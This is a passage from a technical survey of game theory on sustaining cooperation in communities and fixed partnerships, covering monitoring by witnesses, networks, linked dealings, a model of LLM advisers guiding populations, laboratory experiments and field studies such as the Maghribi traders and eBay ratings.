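The bound μ² applies beyond tolerant contagion. It holds for every coordination-proof equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy without randomising their own choices, with or without probation or second chances. Clark and colleagues define coordination-proofness for each meeting separately. A partner's payoff in a meeting consists of what they earn now and the value of the record they leave with. In any equilibrium, neither partner would gain by deviating alone from the prescribed choices. Coordination-proofness also requires that no other pair of choices with this property be better for both partners. Otherwise the two could agree on the better pair, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

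Any coordination-proof equilibrium divides the population into people who cooperate with one another and people who always defect. Nobody cooperates with someone they expect to defect, since the project would fail anyway, so anyone who cooperates with somebody must value a success enough to forgo g. When two such players meet, both cooperating and both defecting are stable, but cooperating gives each of them more now and better prospects later, so coordination-proofness requires it. The bound follows because the player with the best prospects can expect at least μ² and at most μ − (1 − pμ)g/p.

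Without the condition, a community can sometimes match a pair. Fudenberg and Wolitzky describe strategies in which everyone cooperates in every meeting except when both partners are in bad standing. A failure may put a player into bad standing, and a success may restore good standing. A player in good standing cooperates and succeeds as often with a partner in bad standing as with anyone else, so bad standing doesn't spread. With g = 0.2 and p = 0.7, very long-lived players get 0.914 this way, exactly the pair's payoff, even though about 29% of them are in bad standing at any time. They don't cooperate in only 8.6% of meetings, those where both partners are in bad standing.

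These strategies work only if g is small and there is a good deal of noise. For very long-lived players with p above one half, g must be below (1 − p)/p, which is 0.43 at p = 0.7 but only 0.11 at p = 0.9. Bad standing hurts a suspect only when they meet another suspect. If accidents are rare, there are few suspects, so the threat is too weak to deter anyone unless g is very small.

These equilibria require two suspects to defect when they meet, even though both would earn more by cooperating and be more likely to regain good standing, and neither would want to defect if the other cooperated. If suspects learned to cooperate with one another, bad standing would no longer be a punishment, and cheating would be profitable in every meeting. Fudenberg and Wolitzky consider such equilibria fragile. People often fail to coordinate, but here the same people must succeed in every other meeting and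 fail only in this one. That seems unlikely if partners can talk, though a strong custom of distrust among outcasts might sustain it. Even then, the community could at most match the pair's payoff, because no equilibrium without randomised choices can exceed it.

Other assumptions matter less or are harder to judge. If one in twenty projects with a defector succeeded, the community's payoff at g = 0.2 and p = 0.9 would still be about 0.94. The result might change more if ℓ were small and projects succeeded more often when one partner cooperated than when neither did. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conjecture that players could then be rewarded and punished by letting one partner gain at the other's expense, which wastes less payoff. They do not know which kinds of outcomes would allow the first-best payoff.

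### What the comparison assumes about pairs

The pair's payoff is also calculated on the assumption that the partners, like the firms in Green and Porter's cartel, never agree to overlook a failure, although both would gain by doing so. This assumption favours the pair. Coordination-proofness does not rule out or protect against such an agreement, because it applies only to what partners can do in a single meeting. Punishment in a community is harder to avoid by agreement, because it comes from strangers who are not part of the agreement. A pair that forgives too readily could therefore do worse than the community, despite the figures in the table.

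The assumption that partners must stay together is less important. Wolitzky's survey covers populations in which anyone can leave a partner and start afresh with a stranger who doesn't know their past. Cheating can be deterred by having each new pair defect for a while before cooperating, as it can when players can change their names. Without noise, one period of defection is enough when g = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, and it lowers lifetime payoff by about a hundredth.

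The same delay can serve as the punishment when projects sometimes fail. At p = 0.9, a public lottery could separate partners after about 23% of their failures, and each would then spend one period defecting with someone new. If the partners are very patient, this is just enough to deter cheating, and they cooperate in about 98% of periods, the same as a fixed pair.

### Small stakes

On these figures, a community is worth having only if dealing with many people makes each dealing more valuable, for example because members can specialise. The table shows how much more valuable each dealing must be for the community to match a fixed pair when p = 0.9.

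| Temptation (g) | Fixed pair | Community | Extra value needed | Extra value needed if players can avoid suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.978 | 0.943 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.956 | 0.834 | 15% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.694 | 36% | 5.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.933 | 0 | no amount is enough | 7.1% |

Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude from this comparison that communities suit activities with little noise and little temptation to cheat, while fixed partnerships suit the rest. If the temptation grows faster than the value of cooperating as the stakes rise, communities are best suited to low-stakes dealings. They connect this conclusion to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on weak ties, the loose acquaintances from whom people get advice or hear about jobs. As in a population with bad types, more patience does not remove the case for small groups.

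Linking temptation to stakes requires assuming that the gain from cheating rises faster than the value of cooperating as stakes increase. This holds in Ali and Miller's model of ostracism, because the temptation there equals the partners' effort, and in many other models, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky know of no direct evidence for it. Karlan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a lending model without noise. In their model, dense networks of friends can secure valuable assets, while loose networks give people better access to small favours such as information.

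The case for keeping tempting dealings within pairs is considerably weaker when people can refuse a partner. The extra value a community needs then rises only from 0.6% to 7.1% as g goes from 0.05 to 0.6, and cooperation does not collapse anywhere in that range. A modest gain from specialisation could therefore justify dealing with strangers even at fairly high stakes. The case for pairs is strongest where people cannot easily turn a partner away and where a failure damages both partners' reputations.

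## When does a larger population bring the payoff closer to the first best?

None of the communities in the last section did better than a fixed pair. With perfect monitoring, or records that keep up with the population, a larger population does no harm, but it does not bring anyone's payoff closer to 1. Size helps only if the extra people supply more evidence about each act, give a cheat more to lose, or bring dealings that the group can judge together. A large population can also act like a small one if most of its members follow a few advisers.

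### More witnesses

Suppose n people see each act, and each independently misjudges it with probability 0.2, taking cooperation for defection or the reverse. The majority's verdict serves as the alarm. If the majority is wrong with probability e, then f = e and q = 1 − e, and with g = 1 the formula for a shared alarm gives a best payoff of

V = 1 − e/(1 − 2e).

| Witnesses | Chance that the majority is wrong | Best payoff (V) | Chance that one witness's report decides the verdict |
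|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.67 | 100% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.87 | 32% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.93 | 15% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 0.99 | 2.6% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.2% |

With many witnesses, each additional one multiplies the majority's error by about 0.8, so the shortfall from the first best shrinks exponentially.

Punishing only when the witnesses are unanimous can work better than majority rule. With three witnesses, it raises the payoff from 0.87 to 0.98. The group then misses almost half of all defections, but patient players can make up for that with longer punishments. They cannot make up for false alarms in the same way, so the damage dishonest witnesses do depends on whom they favour. If three of eleven witnesses are dishonest, the best payoff under majority rule stays above 0.99 when they always clear the accused but falls to 0.74 when they always accuse.

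The exponential improvement requires the witnesses' mistakes to be independent. If 5% of the deliveries a seller sends go missing, every witness to a missing delivery sees the same empty doorstep. Even with perfect witnesses, f stays at 0.05 and the payoff cannot exceed 0.947. The noise in Sugaya and Wolitzky's impossibility theorems is of this kind, because it affects a player's result before anyone observes it. Witnesses who repeat what the first one said are also no better than a single witness.

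Witnesses also need a reason to pay attention. With eleven witnesses, each report decides the verdict only 2.6% of the time, so someone who finds watching a nuisance may leave it to the other ten. If several do so, the group loses the accuracy that having more witnesses seemed to provide.

Finally, the people who will punish must learn the verdict. Wolitzky's survey describes folk theorems for networks in which players must pool scattered observations. These theorems typically require that the network stay connected when any one player is removed, so that no single player can block the news.

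A larger population adds no witnesses when strangers meet in pairs and only the partner sees each act. But if everyone in a group watches everyone else, growth can overcome even the weakness of collective punishment. Suppose the other N − 1 members judge each act by majority, and one verdict against anybody stops all cooperation for a time. With g = 1, the best payoff is 0.38 for four members, 0.54 for six, 0.78 for ten and 0.99 for 26. The payoff rises because the chance of a false verdict falls faster than the number of members who could be wrongly judged increases. When each member's alarm had a fixed error rate, the same kind of punishment ruled out cooperation among twelve. Majority judgment does require a lot of monitoring, since each of the 26 members has to watch 25 others.

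### More people to lose

A cheat in a larger group may also have more to lose. Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, studies players who each choose how much to contribute, such as villagers who maintain a school. Contributing x costs the player x and gives every other player a benefit that rises with x, but more and more slowly. Each period, players see some of the others' contributions exactly and nothing about the rest. They do not see how well the school is doing.

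Under the simplest threat, players contribute a fixed amount until they see somebody contribute less than expected, and then stop for ever. Other players see them stop and do the same, so the news spreads from observer to observer. If everyone is equally well monitored, the highest contribution x that this threat can sustain satisfies

x = (1 − δ) Σ δ^t L(t) f(x),

where L(t) is the expected number of other players who have learned of a shortfall t periods after it happened. The left side is what a player saves each period by not contributing. The right side is the average benefit that the player loses as others stop. Wolitzky proves that no other strategies can guarantee a higher contribution, if the guarantee has to hold whatever players know about who has seen whom. Players do not hesitate to carry out the threat, as they sometimes do under contagion, because at the highest sustainable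 contribution they are exactly indifferent beforehand and strictly prefer to stop once others have.

For a given benefit, the contributions a group can sustain depend only on the discounted sum of the numbers who have learned of a shortfall, including the shirker. Wolitzky calls this sum the effective contagiousness of the monitoring. It usually grows with the population, so larger groups sustain larger contributions to a pure public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others. If members must divide the good, each person's benefit from a contribution falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the group. Contributions then rise with N only if a larger *fraction* of the group learns of a shortfall in the same time, which is unusual. A village well lies between these cases because a few more households hardly get in each other's way, but eventually they have to queue.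 Wolitzky therefore expects contributions per household to be highest at an intermediate size.

Players in a larger group can contribute more without getting closer to the first-best payoff, because the first-best contribution to a pure public good also grows with the group. The table uses Wolitzky's example of players arranged in a circle, where each sees only their two neighbours, with f(x) = √x and δ = 0.9.

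| Players | Highest sustainable contribution | First-best contribution | Best payoff as a share of the first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 54 | 25 | 100% |
| 31 | 204 | 225 | 99.8% |
| 101 | 321 | 2,500 | 59% |
| 1,001 | 324 | 250,000 | 7% |

As N grows, contributions rise throughout the table, but the payoff as a share of the first best falls from 100% to a small fraction. News of a shortfall travels one place in each direction per period, so a shirker loses almost nothing from people far around the circle. If members divide the good among themselves, both contributions in the table are divided by N², and the last column is unchanged. In this example, a group therefore gets close to the first best when a large share of its members hear of a shortfall soon, whatever its size. If every member sees every other, the first best is sustainable at any N once δ reaches 1/2.

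Wolitzky's (2014) corrigendum to *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* corrects the proof of the main theorem, which needs a slightly stronger assumption when some players get no benefit from others' contributions. The correction does not affect the results on group size given here, because in them every player benefits from every other player's contributions.

Close-knit groups benefit from the fast spread of news. *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies* (Ali and Miller, 2013) uses nearly the same model of Ann, Bob and Carol as their work on ostracism, in which partners choose the stakes of each meeting. Here victims spread the news by shirking rather than talking, so nobody has to be persuaded to report. After Ann cheats Bob, he wants to shirk on Carol because Ann's future cooperation no longer gives him a reason to behave.

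With λ/r = 10, as in the ostracism example, the sustainable stakes rise from 10 for a pair to 13.2 for three people who all deal with one another, 19.0 for five and 33.8 for eleven. Each additional partner is one more relationship a cheater can lose and one more route by which news of the cheating can spread. With perfect information, the stakes for the three larger groups would be 20, 40 and 100, so the shortfall grows with group size.

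The arrangement of the links matters as much as their number. Six people in a ring, each with two partners, can sustain stakes of only 10.3, because news of a deviation has to travel around the ring to reach the deviator's other partner. In two separate triangles, the same six can sustain 13.2. Ali and Miller prove that if nobody can have more than d partners, the best network consists of separate groups of d + 1 people who all deal with one another. They consider only equilibria in which partners behave the same way at every meeting until somebody deviates. So 1,001 people who can each have at most ten partners do best in 91 closed groups of eleven, and growth beyond eleven people only adds more groups. Balmaceda and Escobar (2013), in *Trust in Cohesive Communities*, reach a similar conclusion for trust games, partly because members of a closed group all know what has happened and can coordinate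 their punishments.

### Many dealings at once

People in a larger population may have more partners, or deal with the same partners in more ways. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that this often does not make cooperation easier, even though a cheat could lose every dealing at once. As Wolitzky's survey explains it, their result concerns firms that meet in m identical markets, where profits add up and everyone sees all actions. A firm that expects to lose all its markets for cheating in one will, if it cheats, cheat in all of them at once. It then gains mg and loses m times the future value of cooperating in one market, so m cancels and the condition for cooperation is still g ≤ δ/(1 − δ).

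Linking helps when one of these assumptions fails. Suppose δ = 0.6, so that a single dealing can sustain cooperation only if g is at most 1.5. One dealing has g = 0.5 and another has g = 2, with ℓ large enough that cooperation is efficient in both. If the dealings are separate, the players cooperate only in the first. If cheating in either ends both, the total temptation is 2.5 and the total loss is 3, so they cooperate in both. The loss exceeds the temptation by 1 in the first dealing, which more than covers the shortfall of 0.5 in the second.

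Linking also helps when dealings happen one at a time. A player who deals with one of ten partners, drawn at random each period, can gain g only once before the others react. At δ = 0.9, separate relationships can deter a temptation of at most 0.9, while ten linked ones can deter up to 9 if all the partners hear of the offence immediately. For the same reason, Ali and Miller's triangle sustains higher stakes than a pair. If Ann met Bob and Carol at the same time, she could cheat both, and the third person would add nothing.

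With imperfect monitoring, players can pool evidence from several simultaneous dealings, just as they can from several periods. With q = 0.25, f = 0.05 and g = 1, punishing only when all m dealings set off alarms gives a payoff of 1 − 0.25/m. As with longer delays, the punishment needed soon becomes so large as m grows that only implausibly patient players could sustain it.

### Populations that follow a few advisers

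Punishing a million people individually requires information about a million people. The task is much smaller if they all take their decisions from a handful of advisers. Four researchers at Bar-Ilan University, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Sustaining Cooperation in Populations Guided by AI*, study this case, with large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on text) as the advisers. They later retitled the paper *Who Is Really Playing?*

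In their model, an infinite population of clients plays many copies of the same game at once. Each client follows the instructions of one LLM, and clients are matched at random. An LLM's payoff is the total payoff of its clients. Everybody knows what share of the clients each LLM advises, but no client or LLM can tell which LLM advised an opponent.

Cooperation can arise even if the game is played only once. In one example, which corresponds to g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, one LLM advises 90% of the clients and another advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large LLM instructs its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small one instructs its clients to defect. The average payoff is 0.945 without any threat of punishment. The large LLM's clients get 0.85 each and the small one's get 1.8, so a large share is a disadvantage here. In other games it is an advantage, and in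 one example a middle-sized LLM does best. These effects disappear if each LLM advises players in only one role, such as buyers, because its clients then never meet each other. The outcomes are then the ordinary equilibria of the game.

Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the repeated game. If a feasible combination of payoffs gives each LLM more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, sufficiently patient LLMs can get arbitrarily close to that combination in an equilibrium where none can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, such combinations include the first best.

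After each period, an LLM sees the actions in the games its own clients played. Because the population is infinite and matching is random, it can work out exactly how often clients chose each action, but not which LLM was responsible. If 1% of clients defect when all should cooperate, any LLM with at least 1% of clients could have told them to.

The proof solves this problem by examining the LLMs in turn. At random times the others cannot predict, the LLM under examination runs a test by giving all its clients in each role the same instruction. The others know its share, so they know the largest change in behaviour it could cause alone. If another LLM is secretly deviating, its deviation will eventually coincide with a test, and the two together will produce a larger change. This clears the LLM under examination, and the process moves to the next one. An LLM that departs from the agreed play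 too often during its own examination cannot produce such a change by itself, so the others punish it for a fixed number of periods.

This argument depends on the LLMs' shares and their number, but not on the number of clients. The proof's bound on how long an LLM can profit before its own examination grows with the number of LLMs, so having more LLMs requires more patience. Shaki and colleagues add that their results carry over to large finite populations.

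A finite example with errors suggests that having more clients would even help, because it makes a large adviser's influence easier to detect, although it makes a single client's defection harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 clients should cooperate but each defects by mistake 5% of the time. The share of defections then varies by about 0.7 percentage points from period to period. An adviser who has a tenth of the clients and tells them all to defect raises the share by 9.5 points, while one client defecting independently raises it by only about 0.1. With a million clients, the random variation falls to 0.02 points and the single defector's effect becomes negligible, but the adviser's effect stays at 9.5 points.

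The result depends on the strong assumptions that clients do as they are told and never change advisers, and that each LLM aims to maximize its clients' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues cite evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgement, but they present the model as a possible future, not a description of current systems. The theorem also gives no estimate of how patient the LLMs must be to reach a given payoff.

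### How many people, and how much patience, for 99%?

Having more witnesses can substitute for patience. Suppose g = 1 and witnesses are wrong 20% of the time. If witnesses judge a fixed pair's acts by majority vote, the pair needs 13 witnesses and a discount factor δ of about 0.51 to get within 1% of the first best. If the verdict has to be unanimous, four witnesses are enough, but δ must be at least 0.71.

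In a community that excludes only the accused, a false verdict harms both the accused and the people who would have dealt with them, so the majority has to be more accurate. Fifteen witnesses per act give 0.991. If everyone learns each verdict at once and members can refuse to deal without blame, this number holds for 17 people or 17 million, and δ again needs to be only slightly above 1/2. If each member has a 1% chance of seeing any given act, a community needs about 1,500 members to average fifteen witnesses per act, and somewhat more to allow for acts that few people see. Further growth raises the payoff only if it adds witnesses to each act.

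If everyone is punished after each verdict, the number of witnesses needed depends on N. The chance of a false verdict against *anyone* must stay below about 1%, which takes 41 witnesses per act among 1,000 members and 71 among a million. Each tenfold increase in the population requires about ten more witnesses, so their number grows with log N. Here too, members don't need to be very patient, since δ can be close to 1/2.

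Patience matters more when the verdict spreads by word of mouth. As with blacklists, the number of people who know, including the cheat, can at most double each round. With 29 witnesses instead of one victim, 30 people know at the start instead of 2, which saves about four rounds. The community then needs a discount factor δ of roughly 0.93 with 10,000 members and 0.96 with a million. The 29 witnesses are also accurate enough to keep the loss from false verdicts below 1% at these discount factors. Like blacklists, however, the scheme is only an approximate equilibrium.

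These figures assume that honest acts never fail by accident. If they sometimes do, and the only punishment is to withhold cooperation, a pair with g = 1 can get within 1% of the first best only if honest acts fail less than about 1% of the time. For a community that excludes the accused, the limit is about 0.5%. Neither more witnesses nor more patience can relax either limit, because the witnesses would be accurately reporting real failures.

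## Do real groups, people in laboratories and AI agents behave this way?

Laboratory games can show how close people come to the first best, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows what the first best is. In the two main experiments on strangers, defecting gained a player the same amount whatever the partner did, so g equals ℓ. The average payoff then equals the share of cooperative choices, so a cooperation rate of 60% corresponds to a payoff of 0.60.

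### Partners and strangers

*Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008; journal version 2009) compared people who kept the same partner with people who changed partners every round. Each player earned 20 cents when both cooperated and 10 cents when both defected. When only one defected, the defector got 30 cents and the other player got nothing, so g = ℓ = 1. After every round the computer drew a number from 1 to 100 and ended the game if it was above 90, so δ = 0.9. A typical session had about ten games and a hundred rounds in total.

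Most sessions had 14 participants. In some, each person played a whole game with one partner. In others, the computer paired everyone anew after each round, and players learned what their partner did but not who the partner was. Full cooperation was an equilibrium in both kinds of session. A fixed pair can sustain it once δ reaches 0.5. Among 14 strangers, contagion deters cheating once δ reaches about 0.82. Duffy and Ochs confirmed that at a δ of 0.9, victims of cheating would also want to pass the punishment on.

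In the first round of the first game, 48% of people cooperated with a fixed partner and 43% with a stranger, a difference that could be chance. Over whole sessions, the rates were 55% and 7.5%. As people gained experience, cooperation in fixed pairs rose from 46% in the first half of a session to 63% in the second, while among strangers it fell from 10.5% to 4.5%.

Shrinking the group to six did not significantly change the result, although defection would spread back to a cheater much sooner in so small a group. Cooperating with fixed partners first did not help either. When Duffy and Ochs switched such a group to random pairing mid-session, cooperation dropped at once and soon approached zero. Groups that switched from random pairing to fixed partners quickly learned to cooperate.

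Some strangers also saw either the average payoff in each new partner's previous match or the partner's previous choice. Cooperation averaged less than 20% in both treatments. Record theory gives little reason to expect more cooperation when players see the partner's previous choice, because a record of a player's own actions cannot support strict cooperation in a large population when g equals ℓ.

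A further treatment suggests why cooperation among strangers collapsed. Before any repeated play, 42 participants stated how many of the other 13 people in their session would have to cooperate in a single round for them to cooperate too. In each session, between 21% and 50% said they would never cooperate, and these people defected in almost 99% of their later choices. The others required a median of eight cooperators. Only 26% of participants cooperated in that round, or three to four people in each session of 14. This was far less cooperation than the willing cooperators required, and the rate in the repeated games that followed was about 4%.

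Participants who never cooperate act like the bad types in the theory, and even one of them is enough to make contagion fail. If 21% of people never cooperate, a random group of 14 has less than a 4% chance of containing no such person.

### Groups of four, with and without names

Strangers cooperated much more successfully in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009). The 160 participants played in groups of four, with random pairing in every period and a 95% chance of another period (δ = 0.95). Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator 5, so g = ℓ = 1/3. Each participant played five games, always with new people. At these payoffs, contagion supports cooperation when δ is at least 0.44.

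Camera and Casari ran four versions. In the basic one, players saw only their own partner's choice and never a name. In the second, they saw all the choices made in the group, but still no names. In the third, names identified the players and everyone could look up each member's whole history. In the fourth, players were anonymous, but after seeing their partner's choice, each could pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner. Camera and Casari later added sessions under the basic rules in which groups of 14 played a single game. The table compares their results with those of Duffy and Ochs, with payoffs converted to the scale on which the first best is 1.

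| Experiment | Group | What players knew or could do | Cooperative choices | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | Fixed pairs | Saw their partner's choices | 55% | 0.55 |
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 strangers | Saw their partner's choice, no names | 7.5% | 0.08 |
| Camera and Casari | 4 strangers | Saw their partner's choice, no names | 59.5% | 0.60 |
| Camera and Casari | 4 strangers | Saw everyone's choices, no names | 58.6% | 0.59 |
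| Camera and Casari | 4 strangers | No names, but could pay to punish | 74.2% | 0.65 |
| Camera and Casari | 4 players | Names and full histories | 81.5% | 0.82 |
| Camera and Casari | 14 strangers | Saw their partner's choice, no names | 23.6% | 0.24 |

In the basic version, cooperation rose with experience, from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two. Camera and Casari's game had a smaller temptation, a higher chance of continuing and a smaller group than Duffy and Ochs's game with strangers, and any of these could help explain the different results. Cooperation was 24% in groups of 14, which suggests that size mattered, since the only other change was the number of games played.

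In theory, this could happen without mistakes or confusion. By the averages used earlier for contagion, 14 players with g = 1/3 would be deterred from cheating at a δ of about 0.65. But at a δ of 0.95, a cheated player seems to do slightly better by cooperating for one more round, which slows the spread of defection, than by defecting at once. To be credible, the threat of contagion would then need one of Ellison's repairs, such as a public signal that cancels past offences. Players all saw the same random number after each period, which could have served as that signal, but there is no sign that they used it this way.

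Players who could see every defection in the group, but no names, cooperated no more than those who saw only their own partner's choice, although in theory the extra information lowers the required δ from 0.44 to 0.25. Adding names to the same information raised cooperation by 23 percentage points.

Paid punishment raised cooperation by about 15 points but the payoff by only 6. On the scale where the first best is 1, each punishment cost the punisher 1/3 and the target 2/3, so together they lost as much as one player earns from a period of cooperation. Camera and Casari also point out that a self-interested player should never pay to punish. The punisher gains nothing from it, and nobody outside the pair sees it.

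### Whom do people punish, and for how long?

To find out how people punish, Camera and Casari estimated how much the chance of cooperating fell in each period after a player saw a defection. In the basic version, a cheated player became 43 to 55 percentage points less likely to cooperate with whoever came next. Contagion depends on this behaviour, but about 40% of individual actions did not fit a strategy of cooperating until cheated and then defecting for ever.

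When players could see defections between other people, they reacted strongly to being cheated themselves but only weakly to those other defections. They therefore did not use the strongest threat, in which everyone stops cooperating after a single defection by anyone. Camera and Casari suggest that players may also have doubted that others would carry it out.

When players could identify each other by name, they withdrew cooperation from the person who had cheated them and kept cooperating with the others. They largely ignored what a partner had done to anyone else, even though the histories were on the screen. The apparent success of reputation was therefore mostly bilateral enforcement. In a group of four, two particular players meet every third period on average, and each pair can enforce cooperation on its own at any δ above 0.5. The experiment can't show whether people would start to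 use the records in a population too large for pairs to do this.

Paid punishment was also aimed at individuals, and it partly replaced contagion. When it was allowed, players who cooperated and were cheated paid to punish in 58% of cases. Of those who paid, 76% cooperated in the next period, compared with 47% of those who did not. Punished defectors cooperated somewhat more often afterwards than unpunished ones (35% against 24%), but this difference became unclear once Camera and Casari controlled for other factors. Most of the benefit seems to have come from victims who paid to punish the cheat and then did not punish innocent people.

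In all four versions, cooperation fell after a defection and had still not recovered more than five periods later. People seem to forgive more readily when a defection might be an accident. In experiments on fixed pairs in which chance sometimes changed a player's choice, the successful strategies let a first defection pass, and many of them tried to return to cooperation after punishing. Camera and Casari's players could not defect by accident, so their persistence in punishing is weak evidence of how long people would punish in a community where such accidents happen.

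### Larger groups in the laboratory

Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni tested larger groups, of up to 32 members, in *Money and trust among strangers* (2013). In each round the players met in pairs, and one member of each pair could help the other. Helping reduced the helper's earnings from 8 points to 2 and raised the other's from 8 to 20. The game continued with probability 0.93, and everyone could see whether players elsewhere in the group had refused to help, but not who had refused.

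Cooperation declined as groups grew, although group size should not matter under these rules. If everybody stops helping after any refusal, a player who refuses gains 6 points now and loses an average of 3 points in every later round, so the threat is enough to deter refusals at any δ above 2/3, whether the group has 4 players or 32.

Players may have reacted only to refusals they met themselves, as Camera and Casari's earlier participants mostly did. In *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games*, Camera and Gioffrè (2022) calculated how patient players must be for such reactions to deter refusals. Punishment spreads more slowly than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who has been refused help can pass the punishment on only when it is their turn to help, which is half the time. The number of people punishing therefore grows by about 50% per round instead of doubling. In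 a group of 32, this contagion deters refusals only if δ is at least roughly 0.92, so a δ of 0.93 leaves almost no margin.

In another treatment, participants also had tokens with no value of their own. They began to give tokens in return for help and to demand them before helping, and cooperation then held steady as groups grew. A token is a simple record of past help, since players normally get one by helping someone. Unlike the histories in Camera and Casari's experiment, tokens work without anyone knowing names or remembering offences.

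In *Group size and cooperation among strangers* (2016), John Duffy and Huan Xie separated the effect of incentives on cooperation from the effect of uncertainty about other people. They fixed the size of the population and varied how many of its members met at a time. Theory predicts that larger meetings make contagion easier to sustain, because a defection reaches more people at once. When each participant played only with robots programmed to follow the contagion strategy, cooperation rose with the size of the meetings, as predicted. Cooperation fell significantly when people replaced the robots, which Duffy and Xie attribute to doubt about what the other humans would do. Martínez-Martínez and Normann explain the fall in cooperation in their larger laboratory groups in much the same way.

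In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) tested whether reputation and punishment lose their effect in larger groups. They analysed the choices of 1,132 people recruited online and assigned to groups of 4, 20 or 40. Each person either kept 20 tokens or put them into a common account, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Contributors therefore got back less of each token in larger groups, and the temptation g rose from 1 in groups of 4 to about 1.5 in groups of 20 and 1.6 in groups of 40.

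Some participants knew that others would see their choice and then pick partners for another game, and that anyone not picked would miss that game. Others knew that group members could spend one token to take three from a person they chose. Compared with anonymous play, reputation multiplied the odds of contributing by 2.3 and punishment by 1.7. Wu and colleagues found no significant evidence that either effect weakened as groups got larger. In groups of 40, 83% contributed when reputation was at stake and 73% when punishment was possible, though this difference could be due to chance.

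These figures suggest that people expect reputation and punishment to matter, but they are weaker evidence that either can sustain cooperation over time. Each group played only once, so nobody had to identify a cheat, pass on news or keep up a punishment. Only 16 participants received a bonus, of two dollars each. Contribution was unusually high in all conditions, at 73% overall, and Wu and colleagues suspect that less cooperative people may have been more likely to drop out.

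### Four communities

Field studies can show how a community detects cheats, whom it punishes and for how long, but they cannot measure how far its members' payoffs fall short of the first best. Outside the laboratory, researchers don't set the payoffs, so they don't know what members would have earned if everyone had followed the rules.

The case closest to Hume's meadow comes from western Kenya, where local committees collect money from parents for primary schools and villagers maintain shared wells. *Ethnic diversity, social sanctions, and public goods in Kenya* (2005), by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty, compared areas with different degrees of ethnic mixing. More diverse areas raised less money for schools and had worse school facilities, and there was weaker evidence that their wells were also in worse repair. Average diversity, compared with a single ethnic group, was associated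 with about 20% less local funding per pupil.

School committees know which parents have not paid, but committees in diverse areas imposed fewer sanctions on them. In Miguel and Gugerty's model, people can impose social sanctions on members of their own group but not on others, so people in a mixed village may know who is shirking and still be unable to do much about it. This limit does not appear in models where every player can withdraw cooperation from every other. It is also distinct from the effect of group size, which the study did not set out to measure. The study measured how often committees imposed sanctions, not how long the sanctions lasted. Lower funding does not measure lost payoff, because the best level of school spending may differ between areas.

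The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, are the best-known historical example of punishment by reputation. They entrusted goods to agents overseas, who could easily embezzle the proceeds. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Avner Greif used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the traders formed a coalition whose members employed one another as agents, shared news by letter and refused to deal with anyone who had cheated a member. In one of his examples, traders heard around 1055 that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a merchant's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

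This punishment was targeted and temporary, as in the models of temporary ostracism, but it ended with repayment rather than after a fixed period. Greif also explained why merchants who had lost nothing would take part. An agent whom others refuse to hire has less future business to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent in good standing to keep him honest.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account in 2012, in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*. They argued that the traders used courts and other formal legal means, and did business with people outside the supposed coalition. In their view, none of Greif's examples shows that the coalition existed. Greif replied the same year that many of the legal cases they cited did not concern long-distance trade, in which he thought courts played only a marginal part. He maintained that the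 traders punished cheats collectively.

The letters are poor evidence of which threat kept agents honest, which is the point in dispute. If a threat works, merchants rarely have to carry it out, so a few cases of ostracism are consistent with either an effective coalition or none. Agents who cheated without being caught left no trace, so the detection rate and the loss from cheating are unknown. Duffy and Ochs found that strangers in their laboratory did not cooperate without institutions to make reputations public, and they cite this to support the view that such trade needed those institutions. Their result supports the need for some institution but cannot show whether it was a coalition or a court.

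On eBay, sellers' records are public and the traders are usually strangers. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed sellers over time in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010). After a seller's first negative rating, sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. Later negative ratings had much less effect. Buyers therefore punished the individual seller, as the theory of records requires, but the punishment was gradual and fell far short of exclusion.

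The weakness was in how the site collected reports. Buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. The threat of retaliation deters a larger share of true complaints than of mistaken ones, which lowers the ratio of true to false alarms. In the earlier table for a shared alarm, halving q from 0.5 to 0.25 lowered the best payoff from 0.89 to 0.75.

In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2016), Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found that buyers' satisfaction with sellers then rose significantly, but sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate. They concluded that existing sellers had begun to behave better, as they should when bad behaviour is more likely to be detected. The study measured buyers' ratings, not both sides' profits and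 losses, so it shows that the market improved but not how far it remained from the first-best payoff. The change also removed a check on dishonest buyers, who can cost sellers money.

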